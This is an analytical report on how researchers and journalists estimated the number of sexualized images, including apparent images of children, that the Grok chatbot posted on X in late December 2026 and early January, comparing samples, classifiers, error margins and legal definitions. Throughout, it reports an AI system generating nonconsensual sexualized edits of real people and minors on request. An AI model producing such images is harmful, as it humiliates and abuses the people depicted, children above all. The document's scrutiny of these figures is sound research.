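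AI Forensics makes the best case for a broad definition. It argues that laws limited to "sexually explicit" pictures fail to cover much of the harm, because putting a woman in a bikini without her consent can humiliate her too, as can removing a Muslim woman's hijab. This convincingly answers anyone who would dismiss the bikini pictures as trivial. But the argument makes the harm depend on consent, and by that standard CCDH's definition wrongly includes a swimwear model's edit of her own photo and wrongly leaves out a picture in which Grok removed a woman's hijab but left her otherwise fully dressed.

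The definition matters most when others reuse the figure. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made nude images on the forum 4chan, introduces its subject as sexually explicit depictions of real people without their consent, then cites the three million as evidence of how far the problem has spread. The researchers used a classifier to keep only sexually explicit images in their own data, and it would probably have rejected many of the bikini pictures in CCDH's total.

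heise's *Analyses*, a report on the German technology site, combined the two published estimates and wrote that Grok had generated "between 1.8 and 3 million sexualized deepfakes". This looks like a margin of error, but the lower number counts only women over nine days and the higher one counts everyone over eleven. Both could be exactly right at the same time.

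## The estimate of 23,000 images of children

The estimated 23,000 sexualized images that appear to show children are part of the three million, so adding the two figures would count them twice. They make up less than 1 percent of that total. Both estimates come from the same random sample of 20,000 images, but CCDH checked for children differently, and it found so few such images in the sample that chance affects this estimate much more than the larger one.

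### From 101 images to 23,338

The Center for Countering Digital Hate says it first used an "AI-assisted process" to search the sample for sexualized images of children. Researchers then looked at the images to confirm that the person was "clearly under the age of 18". They confirmed 101 images, about 0.5 percent of the sample.

Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X, which gives the total of 23,338. Eleven days contain 950,400 seconds, so Grok posted one such image about every 41 seconds. Gilmour (2026) repeated this rate in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, as did many other reports. The rate is an average, and Grok probably posted these images faster after New Year, when it was posting far more images of every kind.

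Like the three million, this is a count of images and not of people. One of CCDH's examples shows six girls but counts once.

CCDH describes the children's ages with varying confidence. Its summary refers to images that "appear to depict children", and its results table has a row for "Likely Children". Both phrases are appropriate because researchers judged age from appearance. The Independent's article, as carried by the news app Newswav, applied the firmer phrase "clearly under the age of 18" to all 23,338 images, although reviewers had confirmed only 101. It also rounded the total up to "almost 25,000".

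In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson said that both estimates, the three million and the 23,000, came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample", but CCDH's report mentions manual review only for the images of children.

### The margin on a small count

When images of some kind make up only a small share of a sample, the standard error of their number is close to the square root of that number. The square root of 101 is about 10, and 1.96 times 10 is about 20. Another random sample of the same size could therefore easily have contained about 81 or 121 such images. Multiplying these counts by 231 gives a range of about 18,800 to 27,900.

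The Wilson interval, which works better for shares close to zero, runs from 83 to 123 images in the sample, or about 19,200 to 28,300 in total. Both methods give a range of 19,000 to 28,000 after rounding. The average time between images would then be 34 to 49 seconds.

This margin is about 20 percent of the estimate, compared with 1 percent for the estimate of three million. To reduce it to 5 percent, CCDH would have needed about 1,500 images of children, which would have required a sample of roughly 300,000. Software could sort that many, since the New York Times put 525,000 images through its models, but people would then have had to look at well over a thousand sexualized pictures of children.

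### Images the search missed

Manual reviewers could reject an image if the AI-assisted search had mistaken a small adult woman for a child, but they never saw the images of children that the search had missed. Even with careful review, the 101 may therefore leave out some images of children, which makes the estimate more likely to be too low.

How much too low depends on the search's recall:

| Share the search found | Images of children in the sample | Implied total on X |
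|---|---|---|
| 100% | 101 | 23,300 |
| 90% | 112 | 25,900 |
| 80% | 126 | 29,200 |
| 50% | 202 | 46,700 |

These are illustrations, because the F1 score of 95 percent that CCDH reports is for the tool that identified sexualized images in general. A tool can do that well and still be much worse at recognizing children. Images of children are also so rare in the sample that a tool could miss all 101 and hardly lower its score for sexualized images.

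Two other losses would push the estimate in the same direction. CCDH's researchers tried to avoid viewing CSAM, so the 101 may not include the most explicit images, if there were any. Early deletions may also have removed a larger share of the images of children than of other images, since people presumably reported them among the first.

Reviewers could also have mistaken some young-looking adults for children. Correcting ten such mistakes would lower the estimate to about 21,000. The requirement that a person be "clearly" under 18 should have kept such mistakes rare.

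### Judging age from a picture

People often can't tell a girl of 17 from a woman of 19 by appearance, so CCDH's rule probably left out many older teenagers. The rule is defensible, because saying that an image sexualizes a child is a serious matter, but it could have a large effect on the total. If 1 percent of the 12,995 sexualized images in the sample showed people of 16 or 17 whom the reviewers could not confidently distinguish from adults, that would be another 130 images. This is more than CCDH originally counted as images of children, and including them would raise the estimated total above 50,000. The real share could be well above or below 1 percent.

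Age is easier to establish when the person pictured can be identified. According to Newswav, CCDH's sample included images of four child actors, whose ages anyone can look up. For an unknown person, a reviewer has only the picture, and Grok made at least part of it. An edit can make a teenager look older or an adult look younger. An invented person has no real age, so a reviewer can judge only how old they look.

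The apparent age may also depend on which ages the image generator depicts well. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, reports in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that children who look 7 to 10 are the largest age group in the AI-made abuse images it finds, while 11 to 13 is the largest in other abuse images. The IWF says one possible explanation is that some generators depict younger children more convincingly. If this is also true of Grok, the age a reviewer sees may differ from the age the user asked for.

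Bouchaud found people who appeared to be under 18 in 2 percent of the AI Forensics images. That is about four times CCDH's share, but the 2 percent seems to include images that were not sexualized.

For these reasons, the estimate of 23,338 sexualized, photorealistic images of people under 18 is more likely to be too low than too high. How far off it is is less clear, because the largest possible error concerns older teenagers, whose ages a second reviewer would also have trouble judging.

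### Cartoons of children

The estimates of 23,338 and three million images do not include drawings. A separate estimate puts the number of sexualized cartoon-style images of children at nearly 10,000. The security news site Red Hot Cyber reports about 9,900, in addition to the photorealistic images.

If CCDH scaled this figure up in the same way, it comes from about 43 images in the sample, which gives a sampling margin of about 30 percent and a range of roughly 7,400 to 13,400. Age is even harder to judge in a cartoon, because many drawing styles give adult characters large eyes and childlike faces.

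The two estimates add up to about 33,000 sexualized images of children, photorealistic or drawn. This total is useful for judging how often Grok sexualized children in any style. It is less useful for counting harm to real children, because a cartoon may show a child who never existed, although a photorealistic image may too.

### Images still online on 15 January

Gilmour reported that on 15 January, a week after the study period ended, 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible in posts on X. On 14 January, X had repeated that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation.

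The other 72 posts were gone, but the figure doesn't show who removed them or how long they had been up. It also overstates how much had disappeared, because direct links to the pictures still worked. If the sample is representative, about 6,700 of the estimated 23,338 images were still in posts on X that day. Because this number is based on only 29 images, it could be from about 4,700 to 9,600.

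X may not have found the 29 images, which were too new for its database of known abuse images. Or its moderators may have seen them and decided they broke no rule. X said it removes "high-priority violative content", including CSAM, but a picture of a child in swimwear may not have qualified.

CCDH's figure of 29 percent covers only the 101 images of children. Newswav wrote that "29 percent of the images remained available on the platform" without repeating that these were the images of children, so a reader could take it to mean 29 percent of all three million images, or about 870,000.

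### What the law covers

CCDH did not sort the 101 images by legality, and its precautions against viewing CSAM would have made that difficult. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) can do this because it has legal permission to view, assess and keep abuse images (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Most research groups have no such permission, so they would need help from a body like the IWF, the police or X to estimate how much CSAM Grok posted.

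British law has a fairly broad test. The main statute for England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978, covers "indecent" photographs of people under 18 and computer-made images that look like photographs, even if they don't show a real child. Juries decide what is indecent by ordinary standards of propriety. If the main impression a computer-made image gives is that the person is a child, the law treats the person as one, even if some physical features look adult. CCDH's reviewers judged age in a similar way.

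British law does not require full nudity either. Courts and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) sort illegal images into three categories by severity. The IWF says the least severe, Category C, includes "nude or partially nude sexually posed children". Some of CCDH's 101 images could fall into this category. An ordinary picture of a child at a swimming pool would not, but it would meet CCDH's clothing criterion if it were photorealistic.

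US federal child pornography statutes set a stricter test. They require "sexually explicit conduct", which includes sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genital area. Most pictures of a child in a bikini don't meet that test, but a picture of a clothed child can. In *United States v. Knox* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld a conviction over videos of clothed girls because of how the camera focused on them.

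US law also treats images of real children differently from images of children who don't exist. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, prosecutors can use the federal laws on CSAM if an AI-made image depicts a real child, but must use obscenity law if the image is entirely AI-generated. Obscenity is generally harder to prove. The distinction follows from a 2002 Supreme Court ruling that struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography involving no real children. A US district court has also ruled that the Constitution may protect the purely private possession of AI-made CSAM, but that ruling does not cover producing it, and the Grok account posted its images in public.

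CCDH's method counts photorealistic sexualized images of children who do not exist together with photorealistic edits of real children's photos. In Britain, equally indecent images of either kind are illegal on the same terms. In the United States, an edited photo of a real child could be CSAM if it is explicit enough, while an image of a child who does not exist would probably fall under obscenity law.

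Britain and the United States also treat cartoons differently from photographs. Britain bans some drawn sexual images of children under a separate offense with a narrower test than indecency, and in the United States drawings fall under obscenity law. The cartoons that CCDH left out of its main figure may therefore still have been illegal. In the European Union, some member states do not outlaw AI-made abuse images, so whether a post on X is a crime can depend on the country.

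Because of these differences, nobody can derive the number of illegal images from the 23,338, but some coverage treated the figure as a count of them. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reported that CCDH had found Grok creating "child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds". Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, had encouraged this reading by calling Grok an "industrial-scale machine for the production of sexual abuse material", a phrase that is easy to mistake for the legal term when it appears next to a figure about children. He apparently meant it in a moral sense that included adults, since he added that stripping a woman without her permission is sexual abuse.

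### Musk's "literally zero"

On 14 January, eight days before CCDH published its estimate, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and added, "Literally zero." Newswav contrasted this statement with the finding that 29 percent of the images were still online, as if one disproved the other.

CCDH's estimate and Musk's statement can both be true, because Musk was referring only to images of naked children. CCDH's researchers were trying not to view CSAM, so their study was very unlikely to find such images. Musk also said only that he did not know of any, which could be true however many there were.

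Better evidence against Musk had appeared a week earlier. On 7 January, the IWF said its analysts had seen dark web users sharing illegal images, including topless pictures of girls, which those users said Grok had made, according to NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026). These images are much closer to what Musk denied knowing about. However, the attribution to Grok rests on the users' word, and the images may not have come from the public X account that CCDH studied. The dispute continued into September, when an abuse survivor alleged that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images, as Robins-Early (2026) reported in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*.

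Musk's denial was also narrower than the question facing regulators, because it covered only naked images of children. In Britain, an image of a child in underwear in a sexual pose can be illegal too, so X could have hosted illegal images even if Grok had never produced an image of a naked child.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The IWF publishes the best-known figures on AI-made abuse images. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 4,586 AI-generated images as realistic child sexual abuse, about 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images they recorded that year. They also found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before.

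*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* (BRF Nachrichten, 2026), a report by a Belgian broadcaster, makes the same comparison. The IWF's annual data give 4,586 for 2025, and the reason for the difference is unclear. It hardly affects the trend, since the increase is 40 percent with the first figure and 38 percent with the second.

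These numbers and CCDH's measure different things, so they are not evidence that Grok made five times as many abuse images of children in eleven days as the IWF found in a year. The IWF includes an image only after an analyst has judged it illegal under UK law, while CCDH's figure includes pictures that no court would consider illegal. More than a third of the IWF's AI-generated images from 2025 were in the two categories more severe than Category C.

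The methods also differ. The IWF counts only images its analysts have assessed, while CCDH estimated a total by scaling up from a random sample. The figure comparable to the IWF's 4,586 is therefore 101, the number of images CCDH's reviewers confirmed. CCDH could sample Grok's images at random because they all came from one public account. If the IWF could sample every website and scale up in the same way, its total would be far higher.

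The IWF's figures show that confirmed AI-made abuse images were becoming more common in the months after the surge on X. But the published totals combine material from many generators, so they can't show how much of the increase came from Grok.

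## The New York Times count of 1.8 million images of women

Conger and colleagues estimated in The New York Times that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. They ran AI models on 525,000 images, about 26 times as many as CCDH sampled, but published less about their method than CCDH did. They do not explain how they picked the images or how confident a model had to be before an image counted as sexual.

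### The rise in Grok's output

Tweet Binder counted about 35,000 Grok images a day in the nine days before 31 December and about 490,000 a day in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. Grok made nearly 600,000 images on the peak day, according to a caption in the Australian site The Nightly's version of the article, *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

This fourteenfold rise covers images of every kind. The Times ran its models only on images from January, so it has no figure for sexualized images in December. Sexualized images of women also rose fourteenfold if they made up 41 percent of Grok's output in both periods, but about 29-fold if they made up only 20 percent of the earlier images.

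The earlier nine days, 22 to 30 December, are also an imperfect baseline, because the surge had probably begun before they ended. CCDH's total covers two more days than the Times total and is about 200,000 higher. If those two days, 29 and 30 December, account for the whole difference, Grok posted about 200,000 of the nine days' 311,762 images on them and only about 16,000 a day in the week before. The rise from that level would be about thirtyfold.

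X was also unusually busy. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. More visitors would have meant more requests to Grok, but X was already very large in December, so its traffic can't have grown close to fourteenfold.

### How the two models sorted the images

The Times used one model to find images containing women and another to judge whether an image was sexual. The article links to both models.

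The first is an object detector, a program that locates things in pictures. Many detectors can find only the categories they learned in training, such as dogs or cars. The one in *Grounding DINO* (2023) is "open-set", meaning the user types in what to look for. The model converts the picture and the words into numbers it can compare, draws a box around each part of the picture that seems to match the words, and scores each match. The user sets the minimum score, so a search for "woman" would keep every image with at least one box that reaches it.

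The detector relies on appearance, so it can't distinguish real women from invented ones. It could also match a teenage girl to the word "woman", in which case the 1.8 million would include some images that CCDH counted as showing children.

The second tool is an OpenAI moderation model that developers use to filter harmful content out of their products. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced it as built on GPT-4o and able to judge images as well as text. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories. OpenAI's developer guide defines the "sexual" category as content that is "meant to arouse sexual excitement" or that promotes sexual services, with exceptions for sex education and wellness.

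OpenAI describes the scores as calibrated. If that holds for Grok's images, about 70 percent of those with a score of 0.7 are sexual by OpenAI's definition. To get a count from such scores, the Times needed a cutoff. A lower cutoff would include more of the borderline bikini pictures but also more harmless images. The tool also gives a yes-or-no result for each category, which the reporters may have used.

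The Times has no estimate of its own for children, and this tool could not have provided one. The tool's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so an image submitted without text always scores 0. OpenAI also tells developers not to submit suspected CSAM to the tool.

It is hard to know how accurate the moderation model was on Grok's images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score of 0.950 for sexual content, which is not comparable to the 95 percent that CCDH reported for its own tool. OpenAI's score summarizes precision and recall across all possible cutoffs, while CCDH's F1 score describes them at one cutoff. OpenAI's score is also only for text, and the document has none for images. The best evidence that the models worked on Grok's images is therefore the Times's manual review of "a selection of the posts", but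 the reporters did not publish how many posts they checked or what they found.

### Why the Times called its figure conservative

Conger and colleagues wrote that they "conservatively estimated" the share at 41 percent or more, but did not explain what made the estimate conservative. They may have chosen a high cutoff for the sexual score. Using two models would also tend to lower the count, because an image had to pass both. If each model found 90 percent of the images it should have found, and they missed images independently of each other, both would find only 81 percent of them. A true share of about 51 percent would then come out as 41 percent.

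False alarms would raise the count. The detector might mistake a man with long hair for a woman, or the moderation model might give a high score to a harmless sports photo. If the moderation model scored each picture as a whole, a picture of a fully dressed woman beside a man in a thong could also pass both tests.

The manual review could have revealed such mistakes if the reporters looked at images that had passed. Finding few mistakes would be enough to support the words "at least" for the 525,000 images. To find out how many sexualized images the models had missed, the reporters would also have had to look at rejected ones. For the 525,000 images, 41 percent is more likely to be too low than too high, mainly because of the double test.

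### From 525,000 images to nine days

If the share was exactly 41 percent, about 215,000 images passed both tests. The Times estimated the other 1.6 million or so by extrapolating to images that the models never processed.

If the 525,000 images were a random sample, the usual formula would give a margin of error of only 0.13 percentage points, or about 6,000 images in the total. But Conger and colleagues don't call their collection random, although they use the word for CCDH's sample in the same article. If it was not random, the formula doesn't apply, and the large number of images doesn't make up for that.

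The total then depends on the share among the 3.9 million images that the models did not examine:

| Share of sexualized images of women among the rest | Total for the nine days |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 million |
| 30% | 1.4 million |
| 41% | 1.8 million |
| 50% | 2.2 million |

How much the share could differ depends on how the reporters collected the images. If they started with the most-viewed posts, the share could be too high, because popular images may have been more sexualized than the rest. Images collected only at certain hours would overrepresent the countries where people were awake. If the reporters downloaded the images after X had begun removing some, the share would probably be too low. Nothing indicates that the Times did any of this, and reporters who wanted a conservative figure had good reason to avoid an obviously skewed selection. Still, "at least" is less certain for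 the nine-day total than for the 525,000 images.

The dates are a smaller problem. The examined images are from 1 to 7 January, so the Times had to assume a similar share for 31 December and 8 January. If Grok posted a million images over those two days, roughly its average rate, and only 30 percent were sexualized images of women, the total would fall by 110,000 to about 1.7 million.

### How 41 percent and 65 percent can both be right

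CCDH found that 65 percent of its sample was sexualized, 24 percentage points more than the Times. The two teams did not count the same thing:

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | Women | Everyone |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Selection | Unknown | Random |
| Dates of those images | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
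| Test for sexual content | OpenAI's moderation model | Pose, clothing or sexual fluids, in photorealistic images |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Much of the gap probably arises because the Times counted only images of women, while CCDH counted images of people of any sex. CCDH did not publish a separate figure for women, but AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 81 percent of the people in minimal attire in its collection appeared to be women. If the same share applied to CCDH's sexualized images, about 53 percent of all Grok's images would be sexualized images of women, which would account for about half of the gap. This estimate is rough because AI Forensics' dates and category both differ from CCDH's.

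Different definitions could explain much of the remaining 12 points. The moderation model detects content meant to arouse, so it may well have given a low score to an ordinary beach photo that CCDH would have counted. A smaller difference in the opposite direction is that CCDH left out cartoons, while neither of the Times's tools is limited to photorealistic images.

Missed images could also explain the 12-point gap. If the true share was 53 percent and each of the Times's two models detected 88 percent of the images it should have, their combined result would have been 41 percent even with CCDH's definition. The published figures can't show how much of the gap comes from definitions and how much from mistakes. Measuring that would require running both methods on the same images.

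The difference in dates explains very little of the gap between the two estimates. CCDH's two extra days contained about 200,000 images. Depending on how many of those were sexualized, CCDH's estimate of the sexualized share for the other nine days would be between 63 and 68 percent.

### Why the two totals can't be added or subtracted

The two estimates add up to 4.8 million, which is more than the 4.6 million images of any kind that Grok posted in the eleven days CCDH studied. Many images must therefore belong in both totals.

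Subtracting the Times's 1.8 million from CCDH's three million does not give the number of sexualized images of men and children. The remaining 1.2 million would also include every image of a woman that met CCDH's definition but not the Times's, such as a woman in an ordinary swimsuit, and every one that the Times's models had missed. It is 40 percent of CCDH's total, about twice the share of men and children that the AI Forensics figures suggest.

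Most of the images behind the Times's 1.8 million probably also belong in CCDH's three million, but neither team measured the overlap. Each count could include images of women that are missing from the other, such as a sexual drawing in the Times's or a bikini picture from 29 December in CCDH's.

The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* said that the three million "included almost two million depicting women", and credited CCDH with that figure. But CCDH did not count women separately, and the figure of 1.8 million comes only from the Times. The confusion may come from the opening sentence of the Times article, which attributes "at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women" to the separate estimates by the Times and CCDH. That is reasonable as a minimum, because if 81 percent of CCDH's three million images showed women, there were about 2.4 million such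 images.

The two teams sorted their images separately and with different tools, and the German technology site heise described their analyses as independent. But the teams counted different things, so their totals can't confirm each other. We can say only that the totals don't conflict, as they would have if the Times had found a share of women well above 65 percent.

### The comparison with MrDeepFakes

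Conger and colleagues wrote that the images from these few days "surpassed collections of sexualized deepfakes" on other websites. Their example was MrDeepFakes, a site for fake pornography that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people in 2023. Those figures come from *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024). In October and November 2023, Han, Li and colleagues collected the titles, descriptions and view counts of the site's public videos, without downloading the videos. They found 42,986 videos from 1,880 users. More than 90 percent of the videos named the person shown, for a total of 3,803 different people.

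The Times estimate is about 42 times that number of videos. At an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, Grok would have passed 43,000 in about five hours, while MrDeepFakes had been collecting videos since 2018. But a video takes far more work than a picture. Video creators needed many images of the person's face, suitable software and a powerful computer, while a user on X could get a picture for free by typing one sentence. Among 58 posts that mentioned a price, Han and colleagues found an average of $87.50 per video.

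The content differs too. The largest category on MrDeepFakes was hardcore pornography, and the site existed to put real people into it without their consent. Grok's images were probably mostly of people in swimwear or underwear, and an unknown share showed invented people or people who had agreed. The Times refers to a "burst of nonconsensual images" when it makes the comparison, but neither of its models could detect whether anyone had consented. The comparison is a fair measure of how quickly sexualized pictures appeared in public, but it would be misleading as a measure of how much abuse took place, since it counts a bikini picture the same as a pornographic video.

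A comparison by the number of people shown or the number of views might also come out differently. Visitors had watched the videos on MrDeepFakes more than 1.5 billion times. The Times gives no view count for Grok's images and no estimate of how many women they showed.

In another respect, the comparison may understate the harm Grok did. A woman could appear on MrDeepFakes for years without knowing it, whereas Grok often posted its picture in a thread under her photo, where she and her followers would see it. Most targets on MrDeepFakes were celebrities, although 14 percent of the 1,942 people whom Han and colleagues looked into fell far short of the site's requirements for fame. On X, anyone who had posted a photo could become a target, and the Times found everyday users among the women in Grok's images.

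MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, and it was not the largest collection. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied two other sites, which they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. One had 104,418 posts in its section for fakes, and the other had 359,400 posts in its categories for AI images, fakes and celebrities. A single post can hold many pictures, and some on the second site hold thousands. With an average of five pictures per post, the second site would match the Times's 1.8 million. Some of those pictures may be genuine photos of celebrities or show people who don't exist, so the post counts don't prove that the site had more deepfakes than Grok produced, but they make the Times's claim about other websites uncertain for the largest ones.

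The Times estimate for Grok is about six times the number of images found on CFake, a site for sexual deepfakes that had been online since 2007. In June 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office, Parquet de Paris (2026), announced the arrest of a man suspected of running the site. Investigators found more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 victims, with about 50 new uploads a day. American prosecutors, who seized CFake's domain and a related one, reported "hundreds of thousands" of pornographic images and videos in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. At its average pace, Grok would have needed a day and a half to post as many images as CFake had gathered in almost 19 years. But CFake's images were pornographic fakes of real people, so the comparison still mixes different degrees of severity.

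## Smaller samples, hourly counts and studies of users' requests

By the time CCDH and the New York Times published their estimates on 22 January, several smaller studies had appeared, most of them while users could still make images for free. These studies don't give a total, but their shares and hourly rates can be compared with those behind the two large estimates. Some also examined what users had asked for, which neither CCDH nor the Times did. Those requests are the best available evidence on consent.

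### AI Forensics' 20,000 images

AI Forensics published its first report on Grok on 5 January. On 2 January Bouchaud had collected 20,000 images, unfiltered by content, that the Grok account posted from 25 December to 1 January. AI Forensics says the collection is not exhaustive and doesn't describe it as random, so the usual margins of error may be too narrow.

One of Google's Gemini models assessed whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether they were in minimal attire (underwear, a bikini or similar clothing), and whether they were a recognizable public figure. The model found someone in minimal attire in 53 percent of the images, and 81 percent of those showed women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in about 43 percent of all images.

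According to the report's more detailed figures, people appeared in 94 percent of the images and 55 percent of those images showed minimal attire, which makes about 52 percent of the whole collection rather than 53. Rounding can't quite explain the difference, but it hardly matters here, because using the lower figure reduces the share of women in minimal attire only to 42 percent.

Both results are close to the 41 percent minimum that Conger and colleagues gave for sexualized images of women. The two teams used different AI models and, except for 1 January, images from different days. If the Times's models had mistaken many harmless pictures for sexual ones, a simple question about clothing would probably have produced a much lower share.

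The match is partly luck, though, because the two counts used different criteria. AI Forensics counted women in ordinary swimsuits, whose images may have scored low on the OpenAI model that the Times used. The Times could also count a fully dressed woman in a sexual pose, which AI Forensics would not. Most of the days AI Forensics covered came before the surge or at its start, when users may have been asking for other things.

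### Thirty images of girls and young women, against CCDH's 101

The Gemini model classified 2 percent of the images, or about 400, as showing people who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud went through these by hand and identified 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Some of the children in the collection looked younger than five.

Thirty images are 0.15 percent of the collection. CCDH's 101 images came from a sample of the same size, so its share was 0.5 percent, more than three times as high. Applying AI Forensics' share to all the images in CCDH's period would give an estimate of about 6,900 sexualized images of children instead of 23,338.

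Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap. For a count of 30 in a random sample of 20,000, the Wilson interval runs from about 21 to 43 images, well below the 83 at the bottom of CCDH's range. The real margin is wider because these images can cluster. Bouchaud gives five examples of requests to alter a teenager's picture, all linked to a single post. Including or missing a few such posts could have changed the count noticeably.

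The dates explain some of the gap, because AI Forensics' collection starts four days before CCDH's, and sexualized images may have been less common then. But the gap remains when only the images in each team's main category are compared. The 30 images are about 0.3 percent of AI Forensics' images of minimal attire, while the 101 are about 0.8 percent of CCDH's sexualized images.

The age criteria should have had the opposite effect, because AI Forensics' criterion would have included more people if both had been applied to the same pictures. AI Forensics included people who looked 18, although its later policy brief describes the same group as "under 18". The Center for Countering Digital Hate included only people who were "clearly under the age of 18".

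The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the other criteria and the search itself. CCDH counted boys as well as girls, and it counted children in sexual poses even if they were dressed. Bouchaud checked only the images in which the model had estimated someone's age at 18 or younger. The median apparent age of the women was 22.5, so small errors could have placed many teenagers just above the cutoff. The model would have had to miss about 70 percent of the relevant images to account for the whole gap. That is a lot, but the different criteria could account for part of it.

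The 30 images are therefore best read as a minimum for AI Forensics' collection. They would cast serious doubt on CCDH's figure only if CCDH's reviewers had mistaken most of the 101 people for children, which is unlikely because their rule was strict.

### Genevieve Oh's hourly count

Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, counted the images that the Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She identified about 6,700 an hour as "sexually suggestive or nudifying", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That makes about 161,000 for the day. Oh later gave WIRED a figure of more than 7,700 an hour for 7 January, according to *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026).

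The two large estimates imply higher rates:

| Estimate | Period | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, all sexualized images | 29 December to 8 January | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues, women only | 31 December to 8 January | at least 8,300 |
| Oh, sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 5 to 6 January | 6,700 |
| Oh, sexualized images | 7 January | more than 7,700 |

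CCDH's average includes two quiet days at the start. Without them it would be about 13,200 an hour, or twice Oh's figure for 5 and 6 January.

A narrower definition could explain part of this. CCDH counted ordinary beach photos, which Oh may not have considered "sexually suggestive". The news reports don't explain how she collected the images, who or what sorted them, or how many were misclassified.

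Oh also calculated that 85 percent of "Grok's images, overall" were sexualized, according to the full text of Bloomberg's article in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. The article doesn't say which images this share covers. If it covers the same 24 hours, Grok posted about 7,900 images of any kind an hour, or 190,000 that day, whereas the Times's data give an average of 490,000 a day for that period.

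These numbers are hard to reconcile. Oh's collection may have missed more than half of Grok's images, or the 85 percent may come from a different set. Either is more likely than an unusually slow day, because the day she studied fell in the middle of the surge, when X was reporting record engagement. If her collection missed that many images, 6,700 an hour is too low as a count of everything Grok posted. The 85 percent would also be too high if her method found sexualized images more easily than others. Neither figure is a good reason to revise CCDH's 65 percent.

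*Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal*, an article in Indicator, a newsletter on digital deception, gave Oh's result as 6,700 images in 24 hours. That would be fewer than 300 an hour, which matches neither Bloomberg's headline nor the figure Oh later gave WIRED. The article probably left out the words "an hour".

Indicator also quotes a much lower rate from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content. Copyleaks saw about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December "in the observed image stream", compared with CCDH's average of 190 sexualized images a minute. Copyleaks's rate covers only the images it observed, so it can't be taken as the rate for the whole stream.

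### Whether 79 an hour was an average or a sum

Oh compared Grok with other websites that specialize in such pictures. Bloomberg reported that the other top five "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". This could mean that each site averaged 79, for a total of 395, in which case Grok produced 17 times as many images as all five combined. It could also mean that the five together averaged 79 over the day, in which case Grok produced 85 times as many.

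Two technology sites chose the second reading. TechSpot added the word "combined", and heise online wrote in *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* that Grok made almost 100 times as many images as the five platforms together. Both were retelling Bloomberg's report, so they don't settle what Oh meant.

WIRED gives a better clue to whether 79 an hour is the total for the five sites or the average for each. Citing Oh's data, it wrote after X's first restriction that X was "now generating 20 times more" sexualized deepfake material than the top five sites combined. Grok's rate had by then dropped to a little over 1,500 an hour, about 19 times 79, so 79 would be the total. But if WIRED used the rate from before the restriction, 7,700 an hour, 79 would be the average, because five sites at 79 each make 395, and 7,700 is about 20 times that. The word "now" makes the total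 more likely but doesn't prove it.

Even with that resolved, the comparison would be loose. Oh counted "undressing" images on the other sites but included merely suggestive ones on X.

### Where users made their requests

Unlike an image alone, a request can show whether the user started from a photo and, if the request was a reply, whose post it replied to.

Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account in the same eight days. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those the user who mentioned Grok was not the author of the original post. The 50,000 posts include every kind of mention, such as questions about whether a claim in someone's post is true, so these figures are weak evidence that users were altering other people's pictures. A second AI model, from the French company Mistral, classified at least a quarter of the posts as requests for images.

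AI Forensics' later brief describes all 50,000 posts as "prompting Grok for image generation", which implies that the 95 percent applies to image requests. The first report does not establish that.

The published figures imply that at least 72 percent of the image requests in the collection were replies to another user's post, provided the Mistral model classified them correctly. About 93 percent of all mentions were such replies, which leaves 7 percent that were not. If image requests made up 25 percent of all mentions, and that 7 percent consisted entirely of image requests, the other 18 of the 25 percentage points were still replies. The real share is probably higher, since some of the 7 percent must have been ordinary questions.

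That still isn't a measure of nonconsensual images. The request may have been to change the background, or the post may have contained a picture of a car. A fan account may have posted a photo of an actress, who hasn't consented even though she isn't the post's author. Someone could also attach their own photo to a reply.

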